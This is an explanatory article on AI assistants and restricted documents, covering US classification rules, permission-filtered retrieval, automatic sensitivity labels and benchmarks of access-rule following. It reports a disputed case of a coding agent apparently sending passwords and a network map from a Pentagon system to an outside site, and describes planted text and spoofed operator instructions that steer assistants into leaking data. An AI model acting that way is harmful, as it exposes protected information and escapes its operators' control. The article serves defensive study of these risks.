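# AI systems and sensitive documents: access limits, classification and output mistaken for official decisions

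## Who may read a secret, who may declare one, and where AI comes in

Governments, companies, hospitals and law firms hold documents that only some people may read, and many now use AI systems to search, summarise and label those documents. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce written answers to written requests. Using them on restricted documents carries two risks. A system may reveal information to someone who is not allowed to see it, and people may mistake its output, such as a security marking, a recommendation to release a file or a summary of findings, for the decision of an official who never made it.

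One proposal for preventing this is to keep forbidden documents away from the model altogether. Another is to train the model to judge what it may disclose. Some people would reserve every classification decision for an authorised person, while others would have machines do much of the classifying because they think people do it slowly and badly. All these proposals start from rules that are older than the technology, of which the American rules are the best documented.

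### The American rules

Classified information is information that a government has formally decided would damage national security if it were disclosed. In the United States, most of the rules come from an executive order, a directive from the president to the executive branch, though nuclear weapons data has its own statute. President Obama signed the current order, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system. The order was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, cited it as the source of the rules in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

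The order has three classification levels, based on the harm an official expects from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The order gives no scale for "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so two careful officials can disagree. If officials have significant doubt about whether to classify information, the order requires them to leave it unclassified. If they have significant doubt about the level, they must use the lower one.

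A person may read classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (commonly called having a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know, meaning they require that specific information for an authorised government task. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't give someone access to every Top Secret file. This matters for any automated system because a file's marking records its level but usually not whose work currently requires it.

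Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is classified. Only someone with written authority may make it: the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate the power by name or position. The information must fall into one of eight subject categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The document must show who decided, why, and when the secrecy ends. Officials with this authority must train every year, and an agency suspends the authority of those who don't, unless it grants a waiver. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or to spare anyone embarrassment.

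Derivative classification applies an existing classification decision to a new document, and the people who do it need no original classification authority. The 2009 White House order defines it as quoting, rewording or producing classified material "in new form" and marking the new text to match the source. That fairly describes what a summarising assistant does, though the order was not written with one in mind. Each derivative marking must show who applied it, by name and position or by a personal identifier. The classifier must respect the original decisions, carry the markings forward and, where there are several sources, list them and adopt the longest period of secrecy.

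Many derivative classifiers work from a classification guide, which records original decisions about which facts on a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. An official with original authority must approve each guide personally and in writing, so in principle every marking can be traced to an accountable person.

Sometimes a fact is new and no existing source or classification guide covers it. If an employee or contractor without the authority to classify produces something that seems to need classifying, they must protect it and send it to the agency that has the authority, which has 30 days to decide. A similar problem can arise through aggregation, when items that are harmless individually reveal something sensitive together. The order allows an official to classify such a compilation if it reveals an association that meets the ordinary standard for classification and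 that the separate items do not reveal.

Declassification is also limited to certain people: the official who classified the information, a successor or supervisor with the right authority, or someone with a written delegation. A leak does not declassify information. Classification often ends at a date or event set by the original official, by default ten years off and at most 25 in ordinary cases. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of their twenty-fifth year unless an exemption applies. Members of the public can also ask for a review of specific documents. Their final appeal, short of the president, is to a panel of senior officials that has more than 1,200 cases waiting, according to ISOO. More than half of these reached the panel because an agency had missed its own deadline. Such backlogs explain much of the interest in automation.

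Controlled unclassified information (CUI) sits below the classified levels, but law or policy still requires the government to protect it. Typical examples are personal data and certain technical drawings. Clearing a system for CUI does not clear it for classified information, a distinction that news reports about "sensitive" government data often blur.

Private organisations have similar arrangements. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client. The client can waive it, and a judge decides if the other side disputes it. Hospital staff who treat a patient may read the patient's records, and American health privacy rules limit most other uses to the minimum that the purpose requires, which is similar to need-to-know. A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company whose AI assistant uses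 any folder to answer any employee may be weakening that protection. But few private organisations keep written delegations like the government's, and it's probably harder in a law firm than in a ministry to establish who decided that a document was privileged.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether a user may see a document depends on their clearance, whether they have signed the required agreement, and whether their current task calls for it. How the document should be marked depends on its content, compared with sources and classification guides. The authority to declare that marking depends on the office a person holds, and skill at judging access or markings does not confer it.

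Who may read a document, who may classify it, and what level it should have are separate questions. An analyst with a Secret clearance may not be entitled to read a particular Secret file, even if the file is correctly marked. An official with full authority may overclassify a memo, and the memo stays classified until someone with authority changes the decision. Colleagues who disagree can file a formal challenge, which the order encourages. An intern may work out the right level for a new report, but someone with authority still has to make the decision.

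An AI system is in much the same position as the intern. Its label, recommendation or finding is a machine proposal until somebody entitled to decide adopts it. An official determination is a decision by a person with the legal or organisational authority to make it. When a reader mistakes a machine proposal for an official determination, the proposal gains inferred authority, a standing that nobody gave it. Measurements of a model's accuracy are relevant to how a document should be marked, and may well affect whether a government changes the rules, but they don't determine who is entitled to mark the document.

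### How a model meets a document

The simplest way to give a model a document is through the prompt, the request that the model reads, by pasting in the text or uploading the file. This doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and the model keeps nothing of the document after the conversation ends. But the service around the model may keep the conversation history, logs and a copy of the upload, perhaps on a supplier's machines and for as long as the contract allows. In practice, the user has also decided to give that system access to the document, whether or not they had the right to do so.

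In retrieval, software fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model. It usually splits the files into passages beforehand and stores a numerical representation of each one's meaning in an index, which it searches for the passages closest in meaning to the question. The Army's Staff Sgt. Star seems to be a modest example. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, recruiters ask this chatbot which waiver an applicant needs, and it draws on a curated collection of approved procedures. Retrieval also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. But the index is in effect a second copy of the collection, so it needs the same protection, and it keeps a withdrawn file until somebody removes it. In return, software can compare each passage's label with the user's permissions before the model reads it.

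Fine-tuning trains a model further on the documents, which changes its parameters, and the model may then retain what the documents say. An operator cannot simply look up which parameters hold a given sentence, or restrict the Secret material in them to certain users. The dependable way to remove a document is to return to an earlier version of the model and repeat the training without it.

The White House order defines a document as any recorded information, whatever the medium. Read literally, that covers a chat log and an index. It also seems to cover model parameters from which someone can recover the text, but this is an inference from a definition written before this problem arose.

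An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can open folders, edit files, run programs and send messages as well as answer questions. The results of its actions remain afterwards, including copies in places where nobody thinks to look. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) describes a disputed case, first investigated by the magazine WIRED. A contractor reportedly connected a personal account for Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, to a Pentagon environment that held CUI. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months with administrative access, and it appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture answered that an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit, but did not make clear whether it was denying the connection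 itself. The environment was on the Pentagon's unclassified network, and nothing in the report suggests that the agent reached the isolated networks for classified material. If events went as WIRED describes, the agent leaked the material in the course of its work, without any unauthorised person asking it a question.

### An analyst asks for a summary

Suppose an AI assistant retrieves from a collection of Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret files. An analyst with a Secret clearance asks it to write two pages on repair work at a foreign naval port and propose a classification marking. Three files are relevant to the request. An Unclassified trade report gives the number of dry docks. A Secret assessment estimates how many warships the yard can repair in a year. A Top Secret report, from an informant in the port office, gives the date on which the largest dock will close.

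If the closing date appears in the summary, the analyst has learned something above her clearance. It makes little difference whether the assistant quoted the report or worked the date into a remark about lower capacity from March. A clumsy refusal can also disclose something. If the assistant replies that a Top Secret report on the dock exists but is off limits, she learns that somebody has a source there. Agencies face the same problem when they answer requests from the public, and the order allows them to refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself classified. The analyst's clearance alone doesn't entitle her to read the Secret assessment either, because she must also need it for her work.

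Suppose the access controls work, and the assistant reads only what the analyst may read. It writes a sound summary and puts "SECRET" at the top and bottom of each page. That is probably the right level, but an identifiable person must stand behind a derivative marking, and so far no one does. The analyst is in a hurry and forwards the file. Her colleague sees an ordinary Secret document and infers authority from it, assuming that someone checked it against the sources and the guide.

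A wrong marking makes this worse. If the assistant had written "Unclassified", the colleague might have sent the repair estimate to a contractor with no clearance. If it had written "Top Secret", people who need the summary would have lost access to it, and later documents drawing on it would have repeated the mistake. The two failures also compound when a closing date appears under a Secret heading, because the date goes to everyone on the Secret distribution list and they will take the heading as a sign that it belongs there.

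In a harder case, the assistant concludes from the number of docks and the repair estimate that the fleet can keep no more than a third of its ships at sea next winter. Neither file states this conclusion, and no classification guide covers it. Because the repair estimate is Secret, the conclusion is at least Secret. Neither the analyst nor the assistant has the authority to decide whether it should be Top Secret.

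### How far deployment has gone

Language models already run on the kinds of network where such a request would arise. The Pentagon uses commercial models in two separate settings, one for classified work and one for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The unclassified setting is GenAI.mil, a platform announced in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. More than 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months, according to department figures in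 Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. By late September, an official was claiming more than two million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Both figures come from the department, and neither measures how many users gave the models restricted documents.

Eight companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks: Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. A Pentagon official acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) that some had active contracts and others had only an agreement, with a contract to follow. Edwards (2026) notes in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*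 that the agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, which Republic World describes as secret and top-secret environments. Newer suppliers said that getting onto those networks now took less than three months, down from 18 months or longer.

Classified use predates these agreements. Anthropic's models were already embedded in military systems when the company and the department fell out over contract terms. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers.

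What the models may do with documents varies. In September, one official complained to Vincent about being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or use the model inside an email inbox. Yet by November, MeriTalk reports, the head of a Pentagon task force was describing agents his team had built with military units on GenAI.mil and other platforms, including one that cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Access may differ from unit to unit. Staff are also under pressure to use the tools. Another official told Vincent that they may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once.

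Federal documents may now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they would once have said "artificial intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026, reported in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires agencies to use the new terms in correspondence, reports and policy documents, though they need not change earlier ones. The new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, so "SI" in a memo does not mean a more capable kind of system.

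A memo of 5 October set up a pilot of AI tools for classification itself, as described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. On 27 October, nearly six months after the agreements, Michael ordered a study of how the department can adopt commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. The study covers facilities, security approvals and, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports, how vendors would access customer data on those networks. The department was still working out how much access to classified data a supplier should have.

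## The case for enforcing access limits outside the model

A model cannot reveal the contents of a document it has never received. Some people therefore argue that ordinary software should determine what a user may read and give the model only that material. In the naval port example, the software would check the analyst's Secret clearance, withhold the informant's Top Secret report and give the model the rest. The wording of her question and the model's behavior would then not matter, because the model would not have read anything containing the dock's closing date.

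The alternative is to give the model everything and instruct or train it to hold some of it back. Security then depends on how the model answers every question it might be asked, and nobody can test them all. Suppose a model that has read the informant's report includes the closing date in one answer out of 200. Someone who tries the question 50 times has a 78% chance of seeing no leak, and may well approve the system. Over 1,000 questions from real users, at least one leak is almost certain. A clearance check, by contrast, compares two database entries. It gives the same result every time, however the question is worded, and an auditor can read the few lines of code that perform it.

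If the software filters properly, deleting the Top Secret report from the archive should not change the answers the analyst can get to her question, apart from random variation in the model's wording. A model that has the report and withholds it may fail this test even if it doesn't reveal the date, for instance by refusing to answer or by becoming vague about the months after the closure.

All this assumes that the model didn't learn the documents in training. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, imagines an analyst working on Iraq whose assistant was trained on all of an agency's secrets. The analyst has no legitimate reason to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, but could ask the assistant for the sources' real names. Supporters of outside enforcement would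 therefore keep restricted files out of the training data and supply them through retrieval, a few passages at a time.

### What the American ban covers

The United States government has made part of this view a rule. On 30 March 2026 ISOO (2026) issued *ISOO Notice 2026-01*, its guidance on using classified information and CUI with AI. Agency staff may not enter either kind of information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment that lacks accreditation for classified information or falls short of the standards for CUI. (The last part is clumsily drafted. Read literally, it bans CUI from environments that do meet the CUI standards, which nobody can have intended.)

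Read strictly, the ban could cover AI hosted on a supplier's cloud, which is arguably infrastructure outside the agency's control. German reports that Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which operated the software platforms and cloud services that hosted it. ISOO defines neither "control" nor "Internet-enabled", so agencies have to interpret both terms themselves. Presumably they treat a cloud as under their control once they have accredited it and bound the supplier by contract.

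The ban covers only which machines may hold the information, so an agency can comply without limiting what individual users can see. Suppose an agency puts its whole Secret archive on an accredited Secret network and lets an assistant answer any user from any file. Everyone on the network has the right clearance and no information leaves it, but most users have no need-to-know for most of the files. The 2009 order forbids that arrangement, and ISOO reminds agencies that they must still follow the order and its regulations in full. Governments mostly use separate networks for separate classification levels, which enforces clearances but does very little to enforce need-to-know.

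The notice also has no specific rule on a system's output. ISOO doesn't say how to mark an AI-written summary, who must check it, or how far a reader may rely on it. The general rules on derivative classification cover some of this, but they don't help a reader who can't tell whether a person or a program put the marking on a page.

### Open, closed and asymmetric systems

ISOO advises agencies to bring together their information and security chiefs, their CUI manager and their classification staff before deciding whether restricted information belongs on a particular system. It sorts AI systems into types to help with those discussions.

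An open system takes in new inputs from users, sensors or other systems, and may change its behaviour or parameters in response. ISOO's examples include chatbots that learn from their users and fraud detectors that learn from new data. A closed system works within a fixed boundary and changes only when its developers or administrators change it. An asymmetric system can draw on broad, regularly updated outside information, but it doesn't use or share what the user enters beyond the session or the boundary the administrator has set.

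No rule depends on these types. ISOO neither approves closed systems for classified information nor forbids open ones. When it announced the notice, ISOO distinguished requirements for agencies from "considerations for AI systems", and the types seem to be considerations. They will probably still shape how officials think about AI products, so it matters whether the definitions are sound.

The definition of a closed system doesn't fit language models very well. ISOO describes such systems as often deterministic, meaning that the same input produces the same output and people can largely know the output in advance. Its example is pre-trained models that receive no updates, or only planned ones. Many language models an agency might install fit that example, because their parameters stay fixed between updates. But their answers to the same question often vary. At each step, a language model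 computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and most services then choose among the likelier ones partly at random. Even if an operator switches off the random choice, small rounding differences, which depend on what else the server is processing, can change the output when two options are almost equally likely.

Fixed parameters offer protection, since a model that doesn't learn from one user can't pass what it learned to another. But they don't make the output predictable. Even if a closed marking assistant labels a hundred reports correctly in one test, an official can't assume it will give the same labels on the next run.

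Retrieval makes the types even harder to apply. ISOO describes a closed system as one that often operates only on data from the time of its creation or deployment, so a frozen model attached to an archive that grows every day isn't clearly closed. The asymmetric type fits it better. But an asymmetric system that consults the public web as it answers is connected to the internet, so the ban keeps classified information and CUI out of it, even though ISOO describes the type as common in regulated settings because it protects what users enter. Its searches could also leave the boundary, and an outsider who saw a query about repair times at one foreign dockyard would learn what somebody is working on. Agencies can avoid the conflict by periodically copying public material onto an isolated network.

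Another problem is that ISOO distinguishes its types largely by what happens to the information a user enters. In the port example, the analyst enters only a question, and the danger is in what the system returns. An asymmetric system could keep her question completely private and still show her the informant's report.

### No read up, no write down

Computer scientists worked out rules for protecting files from their own users decades before language models existed. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the American research organisation MITRE, described mathematically how one computer could hold files at several levels, for people with different clearances, without mixing them. Theirs is the best-known model of mandatory access control, in which a central policy fixes who may open what and users can't override it. (In ordinary file sharing, the owner of a file can give it to anyone.)

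In this model every file and every running program has a label with two parts, a level and a set of categories, such as regions or projects. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's ("no read up"), and may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's ("no write down"). The categories help enforce need-to-know. A program running for an analyst at (Secret, {naval}) can't open a file at (Secret, {naval, informants}), although both are Secret.

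The rule against writing down guards against programs more than people. A person with a clearance has already promised not to copy secrets into public files, but may run a faulty or malicious program. That program has all of the person's access and could copy a Secret file into an Unclassified one without anybody noticing. Under the rule, the computer blocks the copy, whatever the program does.

The old rules of mandatory access control suit language models well because they confine untrusted programs without anyone having to understand the programs. Nobody can yet examine a model's parameters and establish in advance everything it will write, so a cautious engineer will treat the model as an untrusted program.

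The rules also explain why the filter has to act before the assistant reads the files. An assistant running at Top Secret may read all three port files. But once it has read the informant's report, it may not write anything to the analyst's Secret screen, not even the number of dry docks, because no one can show that its answer contains nothing from the report. To be useful to her, it has to run at her level from the start.

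Without exceptions, the rule against writing information to a lower classification level would let information move only upwards. But officials declassify reports and remove sensitive paragraphs, and some program has to carry out the transfer. Bell and LaPadula therefore allowed for "trusted" programs, which are exempt from the rule because someone has established that they won't misuse the exemption. An assistant that decided which sentences from a Secret file were safe for an uncleared reader would need that exemption, and people who favour outside enforcement would not grant it.

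### Filtering before the search

Permission-filtered retrieval applies these ideas to an archive. Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, designed a version for NATO's classification levels, which run from Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret. Their starting example is a user with a Confidential clearance who gets a model to reproduce a Secret NATO document. In their scheme, each user has one clearance and one or more roles, such as accounting or human resources. Each document has one level, and each role gives access to certain documents. The search covers only documents that pass both checks, so the scheme can work even with an unmodified commercial model. Özgür and Uygun also sketch a version with separately trained experts for each role and level. They report no tests of either version, so the paper doesn't establish how often either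 would fail.

With the port example, the procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. **Identify the user.** The analyst signs in, and the software looks up her clearance, her nondisclosure agreement and her current assignments. The search must run with her permissions. If it ran with the assistant's own, which are usually wider, any user could borrow them by asking a question.
2. **Filter by level.** The software excludes the Top Secret report and every passage in the index that came from it.
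3. **Filter by need-to-know.** The Secret assessment of repair capacity stays in only if her assignment covers the port. Otherwise the Unclassified trade report is all that remains.
4. **Retrieve.** The software ranks the remaining passages by how close they are in meaning to her question, and gives the closest ones to the model.
5. **Answer.** The model writes the two pages from those passages.
6. **Mark.** The software compares the labels of the passages and puts the highest of them on the answer. Here that is Secret.

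The order of these steps matters. Suppose the software fetched the ten closest passages from the whole archive and then dropped the ones she may not see. If she got nine or ten passages on most questions and only two on this one, she might conclude that the archive holds many passages about the dock that she may not see. Stored answers can also defeat the filter. If the assistant saves a summary it wrote for a colleague with a Top Secret clearance and reuses it for her, she learns the closing date. An operator can prevent this by giving saved answers their own labels or deleting them. German describes secure systems that often erase questions and answers at the end of each session, which also stops anyone from training on them later.

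Need-to-know is the weakest step because usually nobody has recorded it in a form that software can check, so the software checks roles, projects or groups instead. A role covering naval forces in one region gives an analyst access to every file on the subject for as long as they hold the post, whether or not their current work requires it.

German describes a stricter arrangement in which analysts search a separate library built for their tasks. The Iraq analyst's library holds no classified documents on China, so a faulty filter can't let one through. Somebody still has to decide which documents go into each library and update every copy of a document that several teams need. Most of the people who explained these systems to German sell them, and his article includes no figures on how often they leak.

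Filtering can mislead people even when it works. The analyst's summary will give the yard's normal repair capacity without mentioning that its largest dock is about to close, and somebody may plan on that number. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the general problem a Catch-22 in her interview with German, because an assistant can't do its job with too little information, but giving it enough means giving it too much.

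Supporters of filtering can fairly reply that a summary the analyst wrote by hand would have been just as incomplete, since the rules have always kept the informant's report from her. But two fluent pages from a system that searches the whole archive may look more complete than her own notes would. One remedy is to put the same notice on every summary, stating that it draws only on documents open to the person who asked. Because the notice never changes, it reveals nothing about any particular file.

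### Marking the answer

A commercial version of this procedure is already in wide use. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Office documents and email, can reach only content that its user can already open, according to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*. Companies define their own sensitivity labels, such as Confidential or Highly Confidential, which are unrelated to government classification. When a label encrypts a file, Copilot will summarise it only if the user has the rights to both view the file and extract text from it.

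Copilot also gives a new document the highest sensitivity label among its sources. According to Microsoft, a proposal drafted from a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief on competitors is labelled Highly Confidential. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that this has applied to files Copilot generates since a release on 1 July 2026, though Copilot in Word had inherited labels since early 2024. Kusenberg, an IT consultant, tested it with papers about an invented company acquisition and got a Highly Confidential report without opening the label menu. As he points out, the label reflects where the material came from and involves no fresh judgement of what the report contains.

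In Bell and LaPadula's terms, text that draws on two files must have a label that dominates both. The lowest such label is (max(*L*₁, *L*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂), which combines the higher level with all the categories from both files. This rule is cautious and marks some text higher than necessary. Suppose the analyst asks only how many dry docks the port has. The search returns both the trade report and the Secret assessment, because both concern the same docks. The model takes the number from the trade report, which is public, but the software still marks the answer Secret, so the analyst can't send it to a contractor without clearance.

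Ideally, an answer's classification would depend only on the passages the model relied on, but there is no reliable way to identify them. A model can list its sources, but the list is also generated text and may be wrong. A careful operator therefore counts everything the model read. Government documents partly avoid this problem because the 2009 order requires classified documents to show which portions are classified. Software can then label each passage separately and leave an Unclassified paragraph Unclassified, even if the cover page has a higher marking. This works only if the original author marked the paragraphs carefully.

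Over-marking gets worse as the model reads more. Suppose one passage in ten in an archive is Secret, the rest are Unclassified, and each retrieved passage is an independent random draw. An answer based on ten passages has a 65% chance of a Secret marking (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and an answer based on twenty has an 88% chance. The figures for a real archive would differ, because passages on the same subject tend to share a level. If somebody files the summary in the archive as Secret, it also raises the marking of later summaries that draw on it. The rule never lowers a label, whereas the 2009 order favours the lower level in cases of doubt.

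Bell and LaPadula's model offers a remedy by letting people work below their clearance. If the analyst wants something for the contractor, she can open an Unclassified session, in which the assistant reads only Unclassified files. She gets the number of docks but not the repair estimate, and can send the result to the contractor. The drawback is that she has to know at the start who will read the result.

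The rule can also assign too low a classification when information is aggregated. It would label the assistant's conclusion about the fleet as Secret without anyone considering a higher level.

The remaining question is who may correct an automatic label. Microsoft said in 2024 guidance that a user could always replace an inherited label. Elsewhere, Microsoft warns that when Copilot creates new content, an inherited label will replace a lower one that somebody applied by hand. Both can be true if the user can change the label again afterwards. This is mostly a matter of convenience for companies, but a government office would find it harder to accept, because a named person must answer for each derivative marking and here a program has replaced a label that a person chose. Organisations that build their own agents must decide such points themselves, and Microsoft cautions that without explicit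 requirements each development team will label summaries in its own way.

### Stale permissions, ignored labels and public chatbots

A filter enforces existing permissions even when they are wrong. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) begins with a fictional comic sketch about an employee who asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. John describes a real weakness behind the sketch. Copilot shows people only what they have permission to see, but many employees have permission to see far more than anyone intended. Managers share sites with the whole company, public links stay active, and nobody reviews group membership for years. Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

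Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. He gave no count, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents. But his explanation is plausible, that companies have long relied on searching being tedious to keep curious staff away from badly protected files, and tedium doesn't stop an agent.

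The port archive could fail in the same way. If the analyst left the naval desk a year ago and nobody removed her from its group, the filter will work as designed and give her the Secret assessment. The error would be in the permissions rather than the filter, and she could have opened the file without the assistant, but she would have had to know it existed and look for it. With an assistant, a loosely worded question is enough, so an organisation that connects one to its archive should clean up the permissions first.

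Software can also fail to act on a correct label. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes how, in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that organisations had labelled confidential, even though the label should have made it skip them. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the fault first came to light on 21 January and affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. John adds that Microsoft acknowledged a code error in February and said it had addressed the issue. The error had bypassed data loss prevention policies, the rules a company sets to stop labelled material from going where it shouldn't.

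The messages were in users' own folders, so the people who received the summaries could generally have read the originals, which made the fault less serious. Still, the AI system was not supposed to process those messages at all, and that could matter a great deal to a law firm that had promised a client to keep AI away from its papers. The episode shows that the software around a model can fail even when a customer has set it up correctly. But the cause was an ordinary programming error, which engineers could find and correct, whereas there is no equivalent line of code to correct when a model sometimes reveals what it has read.

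Encryption gives some protection against such errors, because a program that ignores a file's label still can't read the encrypted contents without the key. For some files, Microsoft recommends labels that encrypt the file and withhold the right to extract its text. Someone can also plant text in a document to steer an assistant that reads it, so limiting the assistant to permitted documents doesn't guarantee that it will handle them properly.

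None of these controls helps when staff take documents to a system the controls don't cover. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. CISA helps to protect American government networks. According to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*, the files were not classified but were marked "for official use only", an older marking that the CUI scheme was meant to replace. The uploads set off automated alerts, and senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed the possible damage in August. The outcome of that review was unknown when The Independent reported the story.

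CISA confirmed part of this in a statement quoted in Hansen's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under ‘Short-Term’ Exception*. The agency said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was short and limited. The quoted statement doesn't address what he uploaded, and Politico's account of that relies on unnamed officials. The dates also conflict. CISA put his last use in mid-July 2025, while Politico reported security warnings as late as the first week of August.

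The department already blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff, but CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer had lifted the block for Gottumukkala as part of an effort to explore AI tools, according to Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*. ISOO's ban, which came about eight months later, would now forbid such an upload if the documents counted as CUI, but such a ban still relies on people to obey it and on managers not to grant exceptions. Coyer, reporting for Bloomberg Government, treats the case as part of a wider pattern in which public AI tools tempt people in companies and government. An agency that forbids those tools without offering a usable alternative is likely to see more uploads like this one.

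Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February to ask whether the report was accurate. He requested a copy of every uploaded document and the unredacted findings of the review, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. An agency can delete a document from its own archive and index, but it has to ask the supplier to remove one from a public chatbot's servers.

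## The case for training the model to judge what it may disclose

A filter works best when each document, or each passage, is either open to a reader or closed, but many are partly open and partly closed. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) describes a personnel file that holds job descriptions and office addresses, which anyone may read, and performance reports, which managers may read only for their own staff. A filter on whole files must either hide the job descriptions from people who may read them or show managers the reports on each other's staff.

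Splitting files into passages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) give the example of one passage that contains both a company's revenue growth, which is public, and the details of an acquisition, which are confidential. They also think labelling ever smaller pieces is impractical for an organisation with millions of documents. They conclude that the model should read everything and control how much it tells each person. Portion markings reduce this problem in American classified documents, but few companies or hospitals use them.

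Supporters also point out that what a person may know sometimes depends on facts they may not know, a problem finer filtering can't solve. In an example from Srivastav and colleagues, an intern may learn that the company was profitable but not see the exact figures. A model that never received the figures can't tell the intern that the company made a profit. In the port example, an official with the right authority might let analysts with a Secret clearance know that the yard will lose capacity next year, but not when its largest dock closes. If a filter withholds the informant's report from the model, the analysts learn neither fact.

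Fazlija and colleagues call the skill a model would need *sensitivity awareness*, which means consistently following the access rules without making up answers or breaking its other instructions. A model can fail by leaking information to someone who is not allowed to have it, or by wrongly refusing someone who is. A useful test has to measure both failures, because any model can avoid leaks by refusing every request, or avoid wrongful refusals by answering every request.

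### Putting the rules in the prompt

The simplest method needs no training. When a user asks a question, the software adds the user's role, the access rules and the documents to the prompt, and the model decides whether to answer. An administrator can change a rule by editing a sentence.

Fazlija and colleagues tested this with an invented company of 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained the record of the employee in question, the records of five others, and two rules. The rules let employees see all their own data, but a colleague's data only if they worked in human resources or supervised that colleague. Seven models each answered three sets of 3,500 questions about salaries, ages, marital status and similar facts. The models were supposed to answer permitted questions with only the fact and forbidden ones with a fixed refusal sentence.

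Grok-2 did best overall. It answered 96% of permitted questions correctly but refused only 65% of forbidden ones. Almost none of its answers were garbled or invented, so it must have leaked information in nearly all the other cases, about a third of the forbidden questions. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, would have ranked first on a test of helpfulness alone because it answered 98% of permitted questions correctly, but it refused only 24% of forbidden ones.

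Some models also failed users who were entitled to an answer. GPT-4o responded correctly to only 59% of questions from users who identified themselves as the employee's supervisor. In another set of questions, users lied about who they were in text formatted to look like the operator's instructions, and no model responded correctly to more than 51% of them.

All seven models are now old, and newer ones may follow such simple rules much better. But the results show that a model can understand a question and still disregard who is asking.

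### A second check and special training

Another method uses a second model call to check the first call's output against the user's permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a single prompt and with fine-tuning. A role-conditioned refusal depends on the user's role, so a clinician gets an answer and an office clerk who asks the same question gets a refusal. Each database in the study had four roles with different access to its tables and columns. The model had to turn a user's question into a database query if the user's role allowed it, and refuse otherwise.

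In the two-step version, one model call wrote the query without seeing the permissions, and a second listed the tables and columns the query used, then allowed or blocked it. On BIRD, the harder of two collections of databases, one-step GPT-4o-mini let through 24% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 5% when the check was added. The share of its refusals that were mistaken also fell, from 35% to 23%. But when the prompts included worked examples, the same model let through more of the forbidden BIRD requests with the check (38%) than without it (27%).

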